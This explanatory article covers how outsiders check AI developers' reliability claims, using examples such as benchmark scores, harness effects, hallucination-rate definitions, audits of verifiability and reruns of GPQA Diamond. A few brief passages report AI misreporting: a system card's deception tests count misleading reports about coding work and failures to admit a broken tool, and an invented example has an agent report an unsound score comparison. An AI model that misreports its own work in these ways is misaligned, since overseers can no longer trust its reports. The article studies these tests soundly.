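# Checking AI companies' claims about how reliable their models are

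## Reliability claims and the outsiders who test them

AI companies release new models with claims about their reliability, such as a score on a mathematics test, a percentage for how often the model states falsehoods, or a promise of half as many errors as its predecessor. The company has usually run the test itself, on its own equipment, and chosen which results to publish. Benchmarking firms, nonprofits, fact-checkers, universities and government institutes also run tests, but they differ considerably in funding and in how much access the companies give them to the models. This section covers which of the companies' claims these outsiders can confirm or refute, and how much effort that takes.

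### How a model answers and how a test scores it

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar products run on large language models, programs that write text one token at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines tokens as numerical representations of words and characters. After a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Nothing in this procedure checks sentences against outside sources unless the product also runs a web search, so the model can write a false date as fluently as a true one. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

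Because the draw is partly random, one question can get several answers. Suppose a treaty dates from 1912, and the model gives "1912" a probability of 70% and "1913" a probability of 25%. If the question is asked ten times, two or three answers will probably name 1913 and go on to explain it. Answers can also change for reasons outside the model. The company may have changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), a search may return different pages, or a newer model may have replaced the old one under the same product name. Wording matters too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models handled a false statement well when the prompt attributed it to someone else, but badly when the user claimed to believe it. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 98.2% to 64.4%.

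Testers measure reliability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every model. The grader that decides whether each answer is correct may be a person, a program that compares the answer with a key, or another language model. The harness is the software around the model during the test. It supplies the model's tools and memory and handles sessions that grow too long. Many models write out their working before they answer, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much computation goes into that. The company reports its tests and the model's known limits in a system card, though the name varies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is one example, with sections on safeguards, misuse and safety tests by independent outsiders.

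Harness and reasoning effort can greatly change a model's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports twelve results for one model on one set of games that come without instructions. With the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it keeps, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort at "none" and 99.9% at "high". Each run cost between $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize regards both harnesses as legitimate. The standard one puts every company's model under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

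"Reliable" can mean accurate or consistent. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while consistency means being right every time on the same question. Suppose two models both score 80% on a hundred questions, but one gets the same eighty right on every try and the other gets each question right four times out of five. A user can learn what not to ask the first model, but the second can fail on any question. Some testers define consistency more broadly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, counts a model as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and under different wordings, so a model could meet the standard by repeating one mistake.

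A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A model that is wrong half the time can still be well calibrated if it expresses less confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. The crudest way to signal doubt is to abstain by answering "I don't know."

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still give more wrong answers, because it abstains less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from the firm's test of factual knowledge as of 30 September. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 50%, but Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and Argon one of 15%. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this rate is the share it got wrong instead of abstaining. Argon therefore gave a wrong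 answer to seven or eight questions in a hundred, and Astra to about nineteen. The firm's combined score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for abstentions, put the two models one point apart. Which model is more reliable depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are for the person asking.

### Four kinds of claim

Most published claims are benchmark scores, absolute error rates, relative reductions or comparisons with rivals. OpenAI's announcements from 2026 supply an example of each.

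A benchmark score is the simplest kind of reliability claim. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to a footnote, this was the highest score at any effort setting, and OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A subscriber using the default settings may therefore have a slightly different setup from the one that scored 98%. To check the score, an outsider needs the problems, the grading rule, the harness and the effort setting, and must pay for the run.

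An absolute error rate is even easier to misread. The same announcement lists a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to be the rate of misleading claims about what the model itself can do, although most readers would take it as the rate of false statements about the world. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that tests for such claims, and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate ones. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so these are probably the same test. OpenAI's 4.2% and the 51% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports for Astra can both be correct, because they cover different subjects and very likely have different denominators. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test behind the 4.2%, because the benchmark is internal.

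A relative reduction in errors doesn't show how many errors remain. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, in an internal test on medicine, law, finance and other subjects where a mistake can be costly. OpenAI gave no base rate. The drop could be from 20 false claims per hundred answers to 9.5, or from 2 to 0.95, and a hospital would want to know which. The number of false claims also falls if the model makes fewer claims, and OpenAI advertised the new model's answers as tighter. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If the older model made those errors, the test set consists of its known failures, and almost any replacement would look better on it. Outsiders also have limited time to compare the two models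 in ChatGPT, because OpenAI announced that it would retire the older one after keeping it available to paying users for three months.

When a company compares its model with a competitor's, it needs to test both fairly. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI reported 63.4% for its model Astra and 58.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and used another Claude model when Fable 5.1 refused to answer. OpenAI disclosed these choices, and they aren't necessarily unfair, but each could have changed the roughly five-point gap.

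Differences between harnesses cause worse problems. OpenAI's tables also put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two numbers were widely repeated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and the 99.9% from a more generous one, and conceded that TNW's own launch coverage had left this out. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

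Even a neutral evaluator's scores can change. OpenAI quoted scores of 61.2 for Astra and 58.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. By 30 September, Artificial Analysis was giving them 53 and 41, evidently on a revised index. The gap between the two models had grown from 2.5 points to 12.

### Who tests, who pays, and what they can reach

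Fact-checkers can test public AI products with little more than a browser. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims its reporters were checking, in neutral wording that a reader might use. The reporters judged the answers and found dozens of major errors. Full Fact is now building a benchmark from questions it asks the models every day, and has announced a first report for mid-October. This kind of testing needs no company's permission and examines the answers people see. The main expense is labour, because someone has to read and annotate every answer. Testers who use only the chat window also have little control over which version of a model replies.

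The programming interface, or API, gives testers that control. Their software can send thousands of questions, name the model and set the effort. For Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. University researchers do much of their testing this way, using grants and their institutions' budgets. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the cost of testing reasoning models has made it difficult for academic labs to reproduce developers' results. Labs can avoid API charges with open-weight models, which anyone can download, by running them on their own machines, where they can also keep them unchanged. Universities also study what companies disclose. Stanford HAI reports that the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

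Artificial Analysis can afford the API bills because it sells subscriptions and private tests. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* offers a subscription at $417 a month per seat, with custom prices for large organisations. The firm also names private backers, including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the firm's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, said that no one pays to appear on the public leaderboard but that AI companies do buy private tests. Some of the firms it ranks are therefore also its customers.

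In the interview, Hill-Smith said that the firm runs every test itself because developers prompt their models differently. He recalled that Google constructed 32 worked examples per topic to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on a general knowledge benchmark. Results also vary a great deal from run to run, especially on short multiple-choice tests. The firm therefore repeats the tests until it is 95% confident that its index is accurate to within about one point, though each repeat adds to the cost.

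Sometimes a company gives the firm a private connection to a model before the public can use it. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, was open only to selected users when the firm published its scores. The model behind a private connection may be better than the one customers will get. To check for this, the founders have what they call a mystery shopper policy, under which they open accounts under other names and run the tests again. They can do this only after the model goes on sale, and they tell the companies that they do it. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no company has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either.

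Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, gets most of its money from philanthropy. The largest gift listed in its *Funders* is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also works for the companies whose models it measures. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small pilot for Anthropic, and developed FrontierMath in partnership with OpenAI. Epoch AI, the outside body behind Astra's 98%, is therefore a business partner of the company that claims that figure. It discloses these arrangements and says that before taking on a partner it considers, among other things, whether it will keep full editorial independence. That is a reasonable safeguard, though readers have to take it partly on trust.

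Government institutes are publicly funded and can ask AI companies for more than a customer can. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release, with their agreement. Governments also pay for outside expertise. The British institute funds and partners with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

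METR is unusually strict about its funding. It has taken no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies it assesses. It also has the deepest access of any group discussed here. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence for the report. The report covered the danger of agents acting against their developers inside the company, which is a very different subject from hallucination rates, but nothing in the method limits it to that subject. In return for access, the companies could decide which of the non-public evidence METR was allowed to show, though they had no editorial control over its conclusions.

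## How to tell whether a published claim can be checked

Few people will get the kind of access METR had. Most have only the announcement and the system card, and the first thing to check in them is whether they give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. A company can describe its test fully and still not show that it supports the claim, for example by documenting every setting of a school algebra test and then advertising the result as "reasoning". But if the company doesn't disclose what it tested, readers can't judge whether the test supports the claim.

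### What a tester needs to know

A product name can cover several models. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT's chat window, while its coding tool, Codex, kept the old one under the same name. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by month, July and August. It also gives separate results for the original GPT-5.5 Instant and for its May and June updates. On a safety test about gore, these three versions gave acceptable answers 60%, 80% and 83% of the time. A tester who knows only that a claim concerns "GPT-5.5 Instant" may test the wrong version, and if the result differs from the company's, nobody can tell whether the company made a mistake.

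Reasoning effort and harness matter just as much, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A single limit inside a harness can halve a score. OpenAI reports in a footnote to the Astra announcement that Sol scored 5.5% on an internal test of exploiting recent Chrome browser flaws when the harness stopped it after 300 turns, and 11.5% with fewer limits. OpenAI's rule of reporting "the maximum at any effort" is clear enough for a mathematics test, but for an error rate, where lower is better, readers have to guess whether "maximum" means the best result or the worst.

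A tester also needs the test items, or at least an account of how the company chose them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company picked prompts on which the model was most likely to hallucinate. Without that explanation, a reader would take the results for everyday error rates. In a comparison, both models must also be tested on the same items. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports that a new method scores 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, up from 52.3, but the older score comes from a different version of the test set. Both scores may be right, but the 5.8-point difference doesn't show an improvement. Someone who reran only the new method would confirm the 58.1 and miss the problem.

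The fewer items a test has, the more its score depends on chance. If a model's true error rate is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true error rate of 4%, that is about two percentage points on 100 items and 0.3 points on 5,000. On the smaller test, the same model could easily have a measured error rate of 2% one day and 6% the next. OpenAI's Chrome test has 20 items, so one extra success in a single run adds five points. Sol's 5.5% would be 1.1 successes out of 20, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs, though the footnote doesn't give the number.

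Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when the model makes few mistakes itself. Suppose ten of a model's 1,000 claims are false. A grader that catches all ten but also wrongly rejects 2% of the true claims will report about 30 false ones, so the published error rate would be 3% when the real rate is 1%. Companies also change their graders and test sets over time. OpenAI's May card gave the original GPT-5.5 Instant 70% on the gore test, ten points more than the August card did. In August, OpenAI warned that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

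Finally, the tester needs the formula used to calculate the rate. A hallucination rate can be the share of claims that are false or the share of responses with at least one false claim, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a model makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, 18% of its responses will contain at least one false claim. If its successor makes twenty claims per response, each with an independent 1.5% chance of being false, that share rises to 26%. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.5, a larger sibling of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that the new model also makes many more claims, which raises the chance of at least one false one. The 23% figure is also ambiguous. Taken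 literally, it means that at most 81% of the older model's claims were correct, since the new model can't be more than 100% correct. That is possible on a set of known failures, but OpenAI may have meant 23% fewer errors.

With all of this, an outsider can repeat a test. Checking the company's own run also requires the model's answer to every item and the mark it received, which developers seldom publish. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims about compressed models, which are slimmed down to need less computing power. None of the 16 eligible sources had released item-by-item outputs for the tasks in question.

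### How many claims pass

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers to see whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric built for the audit and found 13 of them (21%) directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to the material needed to repeat the evaluation.

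A company could fix the first two problems by writing a few more sentences. The third is harder to fix because some tests use material that a company has good reason to withhold. For example, OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users reported errors, and it could not reasonably publish people's medical questions.

The 21% is a rough figure, and Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The claims also came from only 16 documents, and claims from one document probably share its faults. Someone using a different rubric might classify some claims differently. Chaudhury may also have a commercial interest in the result. In Chaudhury and Chitor's *On AI Benchmarking*, an Archie Chaudhury, presumably the same person, speaks for LayerLens, a company that runs benchmarks independently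 of the developers. LayerLens benefits from a finding that developers' own claims are hard to verify, though this doesn't make the finding wrong.

A second audit had somewhat better results for developers, though most claims fell short in both audits. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported. The two audits aren't directly comparable. Mahule drew the claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests other people's models and publishes its methods. "Well supported" also sounds like an easier standard than "directly verifiable".

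Neither audit measured how many claims were true. A company can publish a correct figure that nobody else can check, and a claim that passes every checklist item can turn out to be false when someone runs the test.

Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures the audit found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is an existing standard for tests of dangerous knowledge. It sets out how developers should present evaluations in their model reports, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks, and was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

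### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026, and some of the figures in the announcement changed within hours. Emily Forlini traced the changes through copies in an internet archive for Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time and then withdrew it. It told Fortune that it could not disclose why, but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

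The first archived copy, from 2:23 p.m., listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was the same at 3:11. The next copy, from 5:20, after the post had gone back up, listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. By the following evening, when Forlini's article appeared, OpenAI had restored the original rates, and they were still on its page on 10 September. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times in the lower ones.

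Other scores changed too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% by the next day, and was back at 87.8% on 10 September. All the scores in OpenAI's table for that test match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so Fable probably lost four problems and regained them two at a time. Astra stayed at 97.6%, which would mean it missed one problem. Sol's score on the Chrome test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might reverse this change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The score did return to 5.5%, but OpenAI added a footnote calling that figure an artifact of a limit that real customers would not face, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier explanation. Some changes favoured competitors. For example, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional.

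An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, also found the changes unsurprising, because the checkpoint, settings, harness and grader are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

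Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, and that higher scores are better for marketing. They also complained that the system card contained "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Whether noise is a plausible explanation depends on the number of test items. With 100 items, the standard error of a 4.2% rate is two points, so a second run could easily produce 2%. With 5,000 items, it is 0.3 points, which would mean OpenAI changed something. Both models' rates also fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which may mean the test itself changed, for example through a different grader. Chen's account explains why a score might move just before a launch, but not why it would move after publication and then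 return to exactly its old value. On the other hand, a company interested only in the best-looking number would have kept the 2%. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the number of items and the settings of both runs.

The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives little detail for checking its claim. Its two short paragraphs and chart cover a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. The text omits the number of conversations, how answers were graded and the error rates. It gives only the finding that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

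The 4.2% may come from a different test, since it probably concerned false claims about the model's own abilities. The card's section on deception covers two tests closer to that subject. One counts misleading reports about coding work, and the other counts failures to admit that a search tool is broken. At maximum effort, Sol's rate was four times Astra's on the first and ten times on the second. Neither ratio matches the 2.9 in the announcement.

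OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the card. On 22 September it recorded that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. This is close to what Chen asked for, although the entry omits the old scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* sets a stricter example. When its audit verdicts changed, the earlier release stayed online so that readers could see the correction.

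### Rewriting a claim so that someone could test it

The 52.5% cut in hallucinated claims from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant is a good example to practise on, because OpenAI published more about this test than about Astra's. The table combines information from OpenAI's announcement and system card.

| What a tester needs | What OpenAI published | What is missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
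| Model versions | Two product names; the newer model is "chat-latest" in the API | A fixed, dated version of each model |
| Effort and harness | Low effort in normal use | The effort in this test, the system prompt, and whether the models could search the web |
| Test items | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | The prompts, or the rule for choosing them |
| Number of items | Nothing | The number of prompts and of claims |
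| Grader | A language model with web access | Its name, its instructions and its own error rate |
| Formula | Two measures: the share of claims with an error, and the share of responses with at least one | Which measure fell by 52.5%, and from what level |

The wording suggests that the 52.5% reduction refers to claims, but it could be a reduction in the share of claims that were false or in the total number of false claims. Shorter answers alone would lower the total.

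The missing starting error rate is a bigger problem. A relative reduction is the drop in the error rate as a share of the old rate, so its effect on users depends on what the old rate was. If 10% of the older model's claims were false, a 52.5% cut brings the rate down to 4.75%, and a user who reads a thousand claims sees about 52 fewer false ones. If the old rate was 1%, the new rate is 0.475%, and the user sees about five fewer.

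The percentage also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A fall from 40 false claims to 19 is a cut of 52.5%, and so is a fall from 4,000 to 1,900. If the models made equal numbers of claims and the errors were independent, the true cut could be anywhere from about 18% to 72% in the smaller test, but only from about 50% to 55% in the larger one. Errors in one response often have a common cause, so the real ranges would be wider.

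A testable version of the claim might read as follows. The details and all the counts are invented.

> In April 2026 we ran GPT-5.3 Instant (version A) and GPT-5.5 Instant (version B) once each on the same 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from medical, legal and financial questions that ChatGPT users asked in March. Both models ran at ChatGPT's default effort, with its standard system prompt and web search on. Grader C, whose instructions we publish, split the answers into claims and checked each one online. It marked 400 of the older model's 10,000 claims as false (4.0%) and 171 of the newer model's 9,000 (1.9%), a relative reduction of 52.5%. Human experts rechecked 500 of the verdicts and disagreed with two.

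This takes six sentences, and OpenAI could write them without revealing any user's question. Outsiders could then sample a thousand questions of their own in a similar way, run the same grader and see whether they get rates near 4.0% and 1.9%. They would also see that the number of false claims fell further than the rate, by 57% from 400 to 171, because the newer model made fewer claims. A company could advertise either drop. Outsiders would have to be quick, though, because the older model was due for retirement and OpenAI replaced the newer one as ChatGPT's default in August.

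OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which accompanied that replacement, reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, the figure was 62%. These August figures count responses, while the earlier 52.5% apparently counts claims, so it is invalid to combine the 68% with the 52.5% and conclude that errors have fallen by 85% since GPT-5.3 Instant.

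The August figures also come only from medical, legal and financial prompts, which are one of OpenAI's three prompt sets. According to the system card, Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets, but Luna reduced them by more than 60% only on this one. Luna's reduction was roughly 30% on the other two, which are conversations that users had flagged and typical ChatGPT conversations heavy in facts. OpenAI calls the typical conversations its primary set, and they are probably the closest of the three to what most free users ask.

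## Running the company's own test again

If a company has disclosed enough about a test, an outsider can rerun it to check the score, but few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. For 180 pairs, it had scores from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the settings that the project treats as the minimum for a rerun, and the outsiders' entries contained about a sixth of them.

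### The steps of a rerun

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is short, public and widely used. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access.

The tester first obtains the questions and checks that the company used all of them. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 80% of the 477 problems would score 76% on the full 500 if it failed all 23 missing ones.

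Next the tester sets the model version, the reasoning effort, the prompt, the limit on the answer's length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Testers choose different settings even for a simple test like this one. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

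Some prompts affect scores more than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on three sets of competition mathematics problems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's own prompt, which does little more than ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level in a fixed format.

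For open-weight models, the tester also has to choose where to run the model. Many testers rent access from a hosting company, and Epoch AI calls faults at these companies the biggest source of error. Some hosts cut answers off early. Amazon's service ignored the effort setting for gpt-oss when requests came through a particular intermediary, so all three effort levels performed the same. Connections can also fail, and a tester who counts those failures as wrong answers will report a score that is too low. CAISI avoided the hosts by running GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled.

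The tester then runs the whole test several times, usually between 8 and 32 for GPQA Diamond, and averages the scores. This is affordable, since one run costs about $19 and sixteen cost about $300 at the prices and answer lengths that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A program that grades a multiple-choice test has to find the chosen letter in a long answer. Vals AI, an independent testing company, looks for phrases such as "answer is (C)", so a model that chooses the right option but words its answer differently may get no credit. In Vals AI's table, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 35%, while an older Mistral reasoning model scored 62% and guessing would give 25%. The low score seems more likely to come from a formatting problem or cut-off answers than from a real decline in ability.

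Finally, the tester calculates the standard error and compares the scores. Sixteen runs of 198 questions produce 3,168 answers, but these are not independent, because a model that misses a question once will probably miss it again. For a model that scores 85%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 0.6 points with n = 3,168 and 2.5 points with n = 198. If the model is fairly consistent, the second figure is much closer to the correct value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, is the usual reference for handling repeated answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this, warns that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by treating all answers as independent. It also reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

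To compare the scores, the tester divides the gap between them by the standard error to get a number called z. If only chance separates the two scores, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so testers usually call a gap significant when z lies outside that range.

### Epoch AI's check of eight developers

Epoch AI did this for eight developers, using the best model from each that Epoch had tested itself. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the scores in the company column are the developers' own. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's score that Mistral had endorsed.

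| Model | Company's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
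| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. The smallest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone, is 0.32. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically, and it found no sign that they had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

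The small gaps are good news, but the test would usually miss a modest exaggeration, such as a company adding three points to every score. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant, and an exaggeration has to be roughly 6 to 9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Six of the seven self-reported scores are also higher than Epoch's. If each were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about one time in sixteen, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The average gap for the seven is 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 198. A gap that small would hardly affect anyone's choice of model, whatever its cause.

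Epoch's standard error is arguably the wrong one for comparing its score with the company's. Most of it comes from the choice of the 198 questions in the test, which matters for estimating how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. But the company and Epoch used the same questions, so that choice affects both scores equally, leaving the variation between runs. Suppose single runs have a standard error of about 2 points, which fits Epoch's experience with gpt-oss. Epoch's average of sixteen runs would then have a standard error of 0.5. If the company also averaged sixteen, a gap above 1.4 points would be significant, and Claude, Llama and Gemini would all exceed that. If the company ran the test once, the threshold would be about 4 points, and no model would exceed it. Even a significant gap could come from a better prompt.

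Epoch AI's choice of one model per developer also left out at least one large mismatch. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got 55%, plus or minus 3, over sixteen runs. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but couldn't establish which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Vals AI reports 59% for the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the same version.

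Vals AI's results otherwise support Epoch's conclusion. Vals AI scored GPT-5 at 85.6%, Grok 4 at 88.1% and Llama 4 Maverick at 69.4%, all within a point of the companies' own scores. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than five points below Google's, but Vals AI tested an experimental version.

### Comparisons that include models from 2026

CAISI has reproduced the developers' GPQA Diamond scores for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in the summer. For GLM-5.2 it also reproduced the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The evidence is weaker because CAISI did this to rule out mistakes in its own setup. A tester who takes the company's score as the sign of a correct setup will keep looking for faults until the scores agree. Epoch AI describes the same habit among people who test open-weight models through hosting companies.

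Outside testers also get different results from each other. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI measured it at 85.6%, a difference of eleven or twelve questions. Someone who saw only the lower score might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, while Vals AI stayed close to the prompts in the original GPQA paper, which may explain part of the difference.

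For MiMo-V2-Flash, another Chinese model, the disagreement is much larger. The developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%, but Vals AI measured 59.3%. A gap of 24 points on the same questions can't be chance. Vals AI probably ran the model with its reasoning switched off or had a technical fault. When a rerun differs this much from the reported score, the tester should check the settings before doubting the company.

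A broader comparison is less favourable to developers. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 scores that companies reported for their own models with outsiders' scores for the same model and benchmark, as of March 2026. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly.

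That is more than four times the average gap in Epoch's table. One reason may be that SPAR included many benchmarks that depend more on prompts and tools than GPQA Diamond does. The project also used a language model to match model and benchmark names across databases, which may have left some mismatches. Its methodology page, *How We Built This*, mentions an audit that found 27 methodological problems, some of them severe. The page also calls a gap of 0.2 points typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0. The size of the result is therefore doubtful, though its direction is plausible.

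Reuel and colleagues also found that scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement. However, the threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, two honest testers can sometimes differ by that much.

Scores on GPQA Diamond are now close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which leaves about seven questions wrong, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Reproducing a score this high shows that the company reported it honestly, but it provides little evidence about which of two leading models is better.

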